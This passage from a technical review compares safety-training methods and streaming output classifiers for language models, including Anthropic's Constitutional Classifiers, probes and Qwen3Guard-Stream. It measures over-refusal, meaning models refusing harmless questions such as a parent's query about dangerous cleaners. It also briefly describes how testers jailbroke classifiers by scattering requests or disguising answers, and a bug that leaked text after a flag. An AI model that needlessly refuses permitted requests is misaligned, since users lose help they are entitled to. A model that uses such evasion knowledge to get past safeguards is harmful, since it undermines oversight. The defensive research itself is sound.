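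Training strength matters too. Lee and colleagues trained ThinkSafe for three passes through the data. Ri and colleagues trained it for one, adjusted a different set of weights, and added a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. STAR-1 shows how large such effects can be. After Lee and colleagues' version of STAR-1 training, the 7B DeepSeek distillation gave safe responses to 52% of StrongREJECT requests and refused 2.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. In *SAVeR²*, STAR-1 training of the same model produced 99% safe responses and 30% over-refusal. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged, whereas the original STAR-1 method updates every weight. That could explain why their version changed the model's behaviour much less.

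These differences explain the size of the disagreement better than its direction. For ThinkSafe, STAR-1 and SafeKey on Qwen3-8B, both teams found that attacks succeeded less often and needless refusals became more common. The one exception was that SafeKey did not lower attack success on plain StrongREJECT requests, where it was already close to zero. Supporters of safety reasoning can fairly say that it adds few needless refusals on easy questions, but it adds more on hard ones, such as a parent's question about dangerous cleaners.

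### Whether the reasoning itself helps

A method that teaches a model to reason about safety can reduce errors for some other reason, such as the choice of training examples. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals while keeping those for harmless prompts. Their error score, the average of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest over-refusal rate, rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7B distillation and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8B one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the score fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. The average doesn't show whether harmful responses, over-refusals or both changed.

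The DirectRefusal method trains a model to refuse harmful requests after a fixed sentence instead of real reasoning. When Lee and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, 28.05% of responses on WildJailbreak were still harmful, and over-refusal on XSTest rose to 37.6%. ThinkSafe did far better on both. This is good evidence against training a reasoning model to refuse without real reasoning, although the two methods also used different data.

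ThinkSafe's training gives the model little practice at working out whether a suspicious request is harmful, which may be why it did less well on harder prompts. To collect refusals, the software tells the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a trace and a refusal, a classifier removes unsafe responses, and training then pairs the rest with the original prompt. The model therefore practises explaining why a request is harmful after being told that it is.

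Asking a model to reason before it answers seems to achieve little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models from four families on safety examples that contained a refusal statement, a rationale, or both. Models trained on rationales alone answered many more harmless but harmful-sounding questions than the other models, and still complied with few harmful ones. Adding a cue to think step by step had small, inconsistent effects and didn't bring the other models up to the same level, so the content of the training examples mattered more than whether the model reasoned aloud before answering.

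Ri and colleagues also checked whether the defences made models deliberate more, by counting apparent changes of mind in the traces. The three training-free defences mostly reduced these switches. In Phi-4-Reasoning, PSR cut them from 0.66 per trace to 0.03, and switches with a measurable effect on the response almost disappeared. Phi's over-refusal rate nearly doubled under PSR, so the model was not simply making the right decision from the start.

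### Rewarding the right verdict

If models learn to refuse because their training mostly rewards refusing, one remedy is to reward a correct finding that a request is harmless. SAVeR², a reinforcement learning method from November 2026, does this directly. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

R = safety reasoning + harmlessness + consistency + usefulness

with each part scored from 0 to 1 by GPT-4o and, by default, equal weights. The safety reasoning score requires the trace to assess the request explicitly. Consistency requires the trace and response to agree, and usefulness rewards safe advice alongside a refusal.

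Harmless prompts that sound dangerous have a parallel reward. To earn it, the model must run the same safety check, conclude that the request is harmless, and answer it well. A model that always refuses scores badly on these prompts, as it does under RECAP, which reported fewer errors of both kinds.

The table compares versions of the 7B DeepSeek distillation. Safety is the average share of safe responses on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and over-refusal is the average over three sets of harmless questions.

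| Training | Safe responses | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| R1-ACT | 78.8% | 49.3% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 96.1% | 22.3% |

Adding the harmless prompts more than halved over-refusal and lowered safety by only three points. If training had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, over-refusal would be about 51%, by the same rough calculation as before. The model therefore seems to have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But it still refuses harmless questions almost five times as often as before training, so this method doesn't reduce both errors either. The claim of lower over-refusal in *SAVeR²* is true compared with most rival safety methods, but not compared with the model before training.

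The improvement also varies between tests. With the harmless prompts added to the training data, over-refusal fell from 42% to 10% on XSTest, but only from 65% to 39% on FalseReject. The harmless prompts came from FalseReject, so the model should have had an advantage on that test.

It's unclear how much of this comes from reasoning. In a version trained without the harmless prompts, removing the safety reasoning reward lowered the share of safe responses from 99.6% to 93.7% on StrongREJECT and from 98.4% to 89.6% on WildJailbreak. Removing the harmlessness reward lowered it much more, to 78.2% and 66.4%. This ablation didn't cover over-refusal, so it doesn't show whether rewarding reasoning helps a model recognise innocent requests.

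### When refusal is the only outcome

Ri and colleagues' comparison records only refusal or compliance, a limit they acknowledge. Those two categories suit requests that a model should either answer fully or decline, but many disguised or ambiguous requests call for a response in between. Suppose a model reasons about a disguised request for instructions to make a toxic gas, then explains which household cleaners to keep apart and leaves out amounts and methods. The classifiers could count that as compliance, and therefore as a successful attack, although it is close to what a safety team would want. If reasoning helps mainly by leading models to such answers, as OpenAI's work on safe-completions suggests it might, this kind of comparison would miss much of the benefit.

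## How a classifier stops an answer while it is being written

A streaming classifier can stop an answer once its score passes a threshold, so a provider doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse. Anthropic has published two such systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor a year later.

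Both papers focus on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone without training would need many detailed answers to make one of these weapons, so a defence can be useful without blocking all of them. The most successful tester of the first system got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions. If a process has ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are probably not independent, since an attack that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

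### Forecasting harm from the opening

The 2025 system has an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the answer. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, mostly on synthetic examples. A written list of rules, the constitution, defines what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote both allowed and blocked prompts and answers, and the researchers translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety.

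The output classifier has a value head, a linear layer that turns the activations at each token into a harm score between 0 and 1. The value head resembles a probe, but it uses the classifier's own activations instead of those of the model writing the answer.

Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier has to predict that label after every token, using only the text so far. Its loss is

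L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over all tokens t.

Here pₜ is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which PreSafe also uses. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

Early in an answer, the score is a forecast of whether the full answer will be harmful. If 30% of the training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the score for that opening is 0.3.

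### Why one high score counts for the rest of the answer

Once the software has stopped an answer, a later low score can't restart it. Suppose a five-token answer gets these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the answer stops at the third token, whatever the later scores would have been. The running maximum, which is the highest score so far, reflects this because later scores cannot lower it.

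Training with the running maximum also changes what the classifier learns. If the answer was harmless, the total cross-entropy rises from 2.1 with the separate scores to 3.9 with the running maximum, because the false alarm at the third token now counts three times. If the answer was harmful, the total falls from 7.1 to 5.0, because the high score at the third token carries over to the later tokens.

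Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token passes a signal back to the classifier. They therefore blended the two:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × score at token t + ω × running maximum at token t

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. From then on, the classifier trains on the same rule the software will apply.

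### Results of the 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to use.

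A revised version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with smaller classifiers. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The guarded model needed 23.7% more computing.

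Much of the protection may come before the model writes anything. On a sample of the outsiders' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model, 2% once the researchers added an input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier might have caught many of the same attacks by itself, so these figures don't show that it matters less than the input classifier.

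One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a mistake in the surrounding software let the tester receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. A provider therefore has to test how quickly its software acts on a flag as well as how accurate the classifier is.

Anthropic first deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that they initially covered only biological weapons. The company had already tested earlier versions in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic also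 runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards. These can't stop an answer, but they can reveal attacks that the streaming classifiers missed.

### Scoring the prompt and the answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. For example, "Combine the two slowly and leave for an hour" could be an instruction for making bread or a poison, and the prompt usually shows which.

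The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. It needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when the researchers gave it the answer too. But that classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the new setup used 50% more compute than the old one.

### A cheap check for all traffic

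To reduce computation, the researchers added a small classifier that scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to stop the answer. Because its flags only trigger a second check, the small classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, then 100 exchanges take 100 units in the first stage and 30 in the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so reducing its compute saves the most.

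Cunningham and colleagues did this with a linear probe. The model has already computed the activations that a probe needs, so running one takes almost no extra computation. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

### Training a probe for a stream

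A probe's raw output at each token is a logit, the number that the sigmoid function σ turns into a score. A single alarming word in a harmless answer can produce a very high logit, so the researchers train on the average of the latest 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2. That token would score over 0.999 by itself, but the average logit across all 16 is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. In deployment, the software uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number. Both kinds of averaging slightly delay a correct stop.

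The researchers also changed how much each token counts in the loss:

L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), summed over tokens t

where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of exp(z̄ ÷ τ) over all tokens).

The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour tokens with high logits, and the researchers used a value of 1. At that value, if three positions have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight.

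| Complete answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the answer turns harmful at the third position, the probe incurs almost no loss for correctly scoring the first two as harmless. If the answer is harmless throughout, the false alarm adds nearly three times as much loss as before. The 2025 classifier had to predict harm from a harmless opening, but this probe can score the answer as harmless until harm appears, so the loss encourages early alarms less.

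On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate with the probe alone was about 1.4%, nearly as low as with a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test counted an attack as stopped if a flag came at any point, even after the model had written something harmful. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeeded.

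The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The software then combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.44.

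### How much the redesign gained

Paid testers attacked each version. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. It also shows how much extra computing the classifiers need, relative to the previous generation.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Cost | Real traffic refused |
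|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the previous generation. Newer classifier models and better software account for part of this reduction.

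The safety gains are less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no safer than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as safe as the two-stage version without a probe, they would produce one or none about half the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed over the course of testing. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

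The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and from classifiers trained to block only chemical weapons. From the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation, the fall is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two versions before it. All of these rates are very low, with 0.05% amounting to five requests in 10,000, and some of those may have been harmful.

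### Whether the classifiers read the trace

A streaming classifier for a reasoning model can score the hidden trace or only the response. If it scores the trace, it can stop a harmful answer before the user receives any of it, but it may also stop a model that drafts something dangerous and then refuses. Scoring only the response avoids that error, but the user may already have read part of a harmful answer by the time the classifier detects it.

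Anthropic's descriptions don't make clear whether its current classifiers score the reasoning trace as well as the answer. They refer to "outputs" and "exchanges", and either word could include the trace. The question hardly arose for the 2025 system, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't write a trace separate from its answer.

There is better evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning users could see. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, explains that Anthropic's safety systems occasionally flagged this reasoning. The software then encrypted some or all of it, which hid that text from the user, but the model could continue its response. The safety systems may not have been Constitutional Classifiers, which entered service only with the next generation of models. Claude 4 models don't produce the encrypted blocks.

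The distinction is less clear for a probe. The trace is part of the model's context while it writes the response, so the activations at each response token can carry information from the trace. A harmful draft in the trace could therefore raise the probe's score even if the probe ran only on the response.

### Ending the reply or changing the model

The simplest response to a stop is to end the reply. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused request before continuing, because otherwise they will keep getting refusals. The classifier would score the request again if it stayed in the conversation.

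The other option is to pass the request to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, describes classifiers that flag Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or apparently aimed at copying the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. A weaker model can give an attacker less help, while someone with a harmless question still gets an answer. Like safe-completions, this replaces a flat refusal with limited help, but the help is limited mainly by the second model's abilities.

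A mistaken switch inconveniences the user less than a mistaken refusal, so the provider can use a stricter threshold. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the January system refused, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered many more subjects.

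The classifier made some glaring mistakes early on. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch in June, though not a few days later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology rules and retraining the classifier in August reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Biology requests that still trigger the classifier, including many about virology, toxicology and drug design, now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has.

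A user may not be able to tell what caused a switch, because text they never typed can trigger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files, web search results and stored memories. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can edit the request.

A visible notice is fairer to users, but it also lets an attacker learn which wordings trigger the classifier. Anthropic at first did not charge for requests it blocked before any output. It now charges for them in the categories with the fewest false alarms, including biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

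Switching models is more complicated when the classifier stops a response partway through. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the software keeps the text the user has already received, and the weaker model continues from it. Anthropic passes on only the text of the response, so the weaker model doesn't get Fable's reasoning trace.

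This effectively prefills the weaker model with the start of an answer that a classifier has just stopped. Peng and colleagues found that models given the start of an unsafe trace often continued it unsafely, and the weaker model could do the same. Opus has its own safety training and classifiers, which reduce the risk. If the developer doesn't stream the response, the software drops the partial text and the weaker model starts from scratch.

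## What faster stopping costs in accuracy and delay

Checking an answer while the model writes it lets a provider stop harmful text sooner, but each extra check is another chance to stop a harmless answer by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that it stops is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Longer harmless texts are more likely to be stopped by mistake. The same classifier would stop 63% of harmless 10,000-token reasoning traces. To stop only 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token answers, the rate at which Anthropic's January 2026 system refused real traffic, it would have to wrongly flag at most one token in two million.

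### Waiting for a second flag

A simple remedy is to stop an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row. If errors are independent, each pair of consecutive tokens has a one in 100 million chance of two false flags, so the rule would stop about one harmless 1,000-token answer in 100,000. The rule also adds little delay, because a classifier that flags each harmful token 90% of the time needs 2.3 tokens on average to produce two flags in a row, compared with 1.1 for a single flag.

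Real errors are correlated because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so whatever misled the classifier at one token is usually still there at the next. If half of all false flags were immediately followed by another, with the overall rate still at one in 10,000, a single-flag rule would stop 4.9% of harmless answers and the two-flag rule 2.5%. Waiting for a second flag would then halve the errors, whereas it would nearly eliminate them if they were independent. Errors also cluster by answer, since advice on household cleaners contains far more alarming words than a cake recipe.

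*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small detector that reads the activations of the model writing the answer. In one test, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless answers when judged only at the last token, and 3.6% when a flag at any token counted. These answers averaged roughly 200 words, so if errors were independent across tokens, a 2% error rate at each token would have led it to flag nearly all of them. The any-token rule also caught slightly more harmful answers, 99.1% instead of 98.4%.

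### Where the harm starts

A classifier loses little by waiting if harmful answers begin with harmless text. Li, Wu and colleagues used a language model to find the first harmful word in each answer, and it was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of answers.

Kelp's training builds in this pattern. It treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, it penalises abrupt changes and any fall in the risk score. Without these additions, a detector can be accurate on finished answers and still be a poor guide to when to stop one. On one test, Kelp's detector without them had an F1 score of 84.3% when judged at the last token, but only 50.9% when a flag at any token counted. With them, the scores were 84.6% and 83.3%.

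Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, found the same problem when they trained classifiers on whole answers and then ran them on partial ones. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each classifier flagged. The last column covers their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge unfinished text.

| Size of classifier | Whole-answer classifier, finished answers | Same classifier, partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
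|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

A provider that simply reruns an existing safety classifier every few tokens may therefore stop a large share of good answers.

### Counting flagged tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on about 29,000 answers with word-level labels. A language model classified each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the researchers then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful. This labeling takes little effort but is crude, because an ordinary word like "kitchen" gets a harmful label if it appears in a harmful sentence.

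Training also links the word-level scores to a score for the whole answer, through the penalty

−ln(1 − c + c × m)

where c is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it. If c is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token.

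In use, the monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, not necessarily consecutive, a rule Li, Sheng and colleagues call delay-k. As they raised k, precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%. About 44% of the dataset's answers are harmful, so these figures imply that the share of harmless answers stopped fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. If only 1% of answers were harmful, precision at the same error rates would rise from about 6% to just under 40%, so most stops would still be mistakes.

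The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their text on average. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so a user watching the text appear might read about 75 words before the monitor stops it.

Delay-k suits long reasoning traces less well because its count of flags never resets. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely flagged, a harmless 20,000-token trace would contain two false flags on average and reach four about 14% of the time. Two false flags in a row would occur in 0.02% of such traces.

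### How soon Qwen3Guard reacts

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream uses the two-in-a-row rule. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains how the developers found the token at which each training answer turned harmful. They cut the answer after each token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large language model judged whether the text before the cut was already unsafe. The developers labeled the first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

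The streaming version's average F1 score is about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers, but it processes each token only once. A whole-answer classifier that reran from the beginning every 32 tokens would process about 16,900 tokens to monitor a 1,024-token answer.

Speed was measured on 813 responses without reasoning traces, in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The classifier's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of responses. This is weak evidence that the classifier can locate the start of harm. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), which used the same responses, notes that the marked sentence was the response's opening sentence in 91% of cases. A system that stopped every response at its second token would have scored 91%.

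The difference from Kelp's data is smaller than it looks, because a first sentence can turn harmful after its tenth word. But the two sets also contain answers from different models, some of which may reach the harmful part sooner.

A harder set of 569 samples contains reasoning traces, each followed by a final response. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these samples. The count probably starts at the marked sentence, because the accompanying chart measures detection delay, but the text could also mean the first 128 tokens of the output. In the remaining third or so, detection took longer or failed. The developers attribute this to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning traces.

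Timing seems to be the main difficulty. On a separate benchmark of reasoning traces and responses, the largest streaming version had an F1 score of 83.6%, close to the 84.0% for the version that reads everything first.

### Stopping before anything harmful appears

A classifier can also stop an answer too soon. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the harmful tokens in 300 answers, then compared the first marked token with the point where each system stopped. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop well before the harm began, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reliance on individual keywords. Their own system's stopping points were distributed much like the annotators' marks.

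NExT-Guard needs no labels on individual tokens. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature j gets a score:

sⱼ = (average on unsafe text − average on safe text) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature that averages 3 on unsafe text and 1 on safe text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each, scores 2. The system keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token it multiplies their activations by their scores, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

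The comparison has limits. Fang and colleagues chose answers in which the harm was easy to locate, and they published the results as a chart of relative positions without error rates. Two sets of stopping points can have the same overall distribution even if they differ on most individual answers. An early stop also does no damage if the answer was going to be harmful anyway. The finding matters because a classifier that reacts to keywords will probably also stop harmless answers that contain those keywords.

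Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, try to learn where harm starts from whole-answer labels alone. Their detector first trains as if every token of a harmful answer were harmful. In later rounds, it uses its own scores from the previous round to adjust the target for each token:

target = β + (1 − β) × share of the total rise in risk so far

The weight β shrinks as training proceeds. With β at 0.2, the target is 0.28 at token 50 if 10% of the rise has happened by then, and 0.92 at token 60 if 90% has. The detector selects which of the protected model's layers to read at each token. Wei and colleagues report that it matched or beat leading alternatives with about 16 million trained parameters. But if the detector learns to react to keywords in the first round, its scores will rise at those words and later rounds may reinforce the mistake.

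### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues take the opposite view of early stops. They designed StreamGuard to act before harm appears if harm is likely to follow. For example, an opening that promises instructions for a weapon contains nothing usable, but most continuations would.

The system was trained on answers cut off at many points. From each point, four models wrote four continuations each, a safety classifier scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the training target. Anthropic's 2025 classifier also had to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer would be harmful, but it learned only from each training answer's actual ending.

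Of the 813 Qwen responses, the largest StreamGuard model stopped 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both wrongly stopped about 4.5% of a set of harmless responses with alarming wording. The improvement is modest, and stopping at the first words would again score well on this test because all 813 responses are unsafe.

A second experiment shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers replaced the average of the 16 scores with the lowest or highest score.

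| Training target | Stopped by end of marked sentence | Stopped later | Missed | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Using the average score instead of the lowest increases timely stops by ten points with almost no extra false stops. Using the highest score instead of the average adds another 2.5 points of timely stops but also 2.3 points of false stops. That is a poor tradeoff for most services, because harmless answers greatly outnumber harmful ones, although ordinary harmless answers should trigger fewer false stops than these alarming ones.

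A forecast also depends on which model generates the answer. StreamGuard's continuations came from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model with recovery training such as RECAP would recover from some harmful openings that those models would continue, so the forecast could overestimate the risk and cause an answer to be stopped just before it became a refusal or safe advice.

### Overlapping the checks with the writing

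Sentence-level checks are a compromise between speed and context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks short chunks of text, split at punctuation. The software holds each chunk in a buffer and releases it to the user only if it passes.

The extra delay depends mostly on whether the model keeps generating text during a check. Yu and colleagues simulated answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, with a 36-millisecond check after each chunk. Pausing for every check delays the answer by 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the model generates the next chunk during each check, only the last check adds time, so the delay is 36 milliseconds.

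Overlapping works as long as writing a chunk takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the check finishes first. At 320 tokens a second, the same chunk takes about 31 milliseconds. The model then gets slightly ahead of the classifier at each chunk, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

These figures measure when the answer finishes. The first words also appear later, because the user has to wait for a complete chunk to be generated and checked.

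### How much text to hold back

The amount of text that a provider must hold back has three parts:

tokens held = tokens in one chunk + writing speed × checking time + detection lag

The detection lag is the number of tokens between the start of the harm and the classifier's flag. With a fast token-level classifier that has no lag, a provider would hold back about two tokens at 100 tokens a second, since StreamGuard models take 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds per token.

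The lag can be much larger than the other two parts. If Qwen3Guard-Stream's 128-token figure measures the delay after harm begins, a provider would have to hold back at least 128 tokens to contain two-thirds of the harmful passages in the harder set. The table compares this with holding back one ten-token chunk for a 36-millisecond check.

| Writing speed | Tokens written during a 36 ms check | Wait for first text, one chunk | Wait for first text, 128-token buffer |
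|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 0.7 | 0.54 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| 100 tokens a second | 3.6 | 0.14 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 320 tokens a second | 11.5 | 0.07 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A fixed-size buffer delays every answer. The delay is shorter when the model writes faster, but a faster classifier does little to reduce it. The one-second delay from RESET, by contrast, fell mainly on harmful prompts.

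### Tokens, sentences or the finished answer

The next table compares the options for a 1,000-token answer written at 100 tokens a second. It assumes 20-token sentences, a 10-millisecond check for each token and a 36-millisecond check for a sentence or a finished answer. The last column assumes that each check has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong.

| What the classifier checks | Wait for first text | Harmful text the user may read | Harmless answers stopped |
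|---|---|---|---|
| Each token before release | 0.02 seconds | Anything before the flag | 9.5% |
| Each sentence before release | 0.24 seconds | Any earlier sentence that wrongly passed | 0.5% |
| Finished answer before release | 10 seconds | None, if the check catches it | 0.01% |
| Finished answer after the user has seen it | 0.01 seconds | All of it | 0.01% |

Equal error rates are the least realistic assumption here. A classifier has more to judge in a sentence than in a token, but each sentence-level mistake also withholds an answer, and actual false-stop rates are far above 0.5%. Yu and colleagues measured how often three systems wrongly flagged a harmless answer at any point. Their own test set, StreamSafe, includes reasoning traces. SentGuard's figure on StreamSafe is calculated from its published average of 7.41%.

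| Test set | SentGuard (sentences) | Qwen3Guard-Stream (tokens) | Whole-answer Qwen3Guard on partial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% | 20.2% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| StreamSafe | 4.8% | 12.6% | 45.4% |

Checking each sentence, as SentGuard does, doesn't consistently produce fewer false stops than checking each token. The token-level system made fewer on two test sets and tied on a third. SentGuard's clearest lead is on StreamSafe, whose examples resemble its training data. SentGuard reacted sooner, catching 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences on average. But that measure counts from the start of the answer, so a classifier can also score well by stopping before any harm appears.

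### Checking a trace that the user can't see

The whole-answer classifier got 45.4% on StreamSafe, which is a reason for caution about scoring a reasoning trace while the model is still writing it. The model may draft something dangerous and then drop it.

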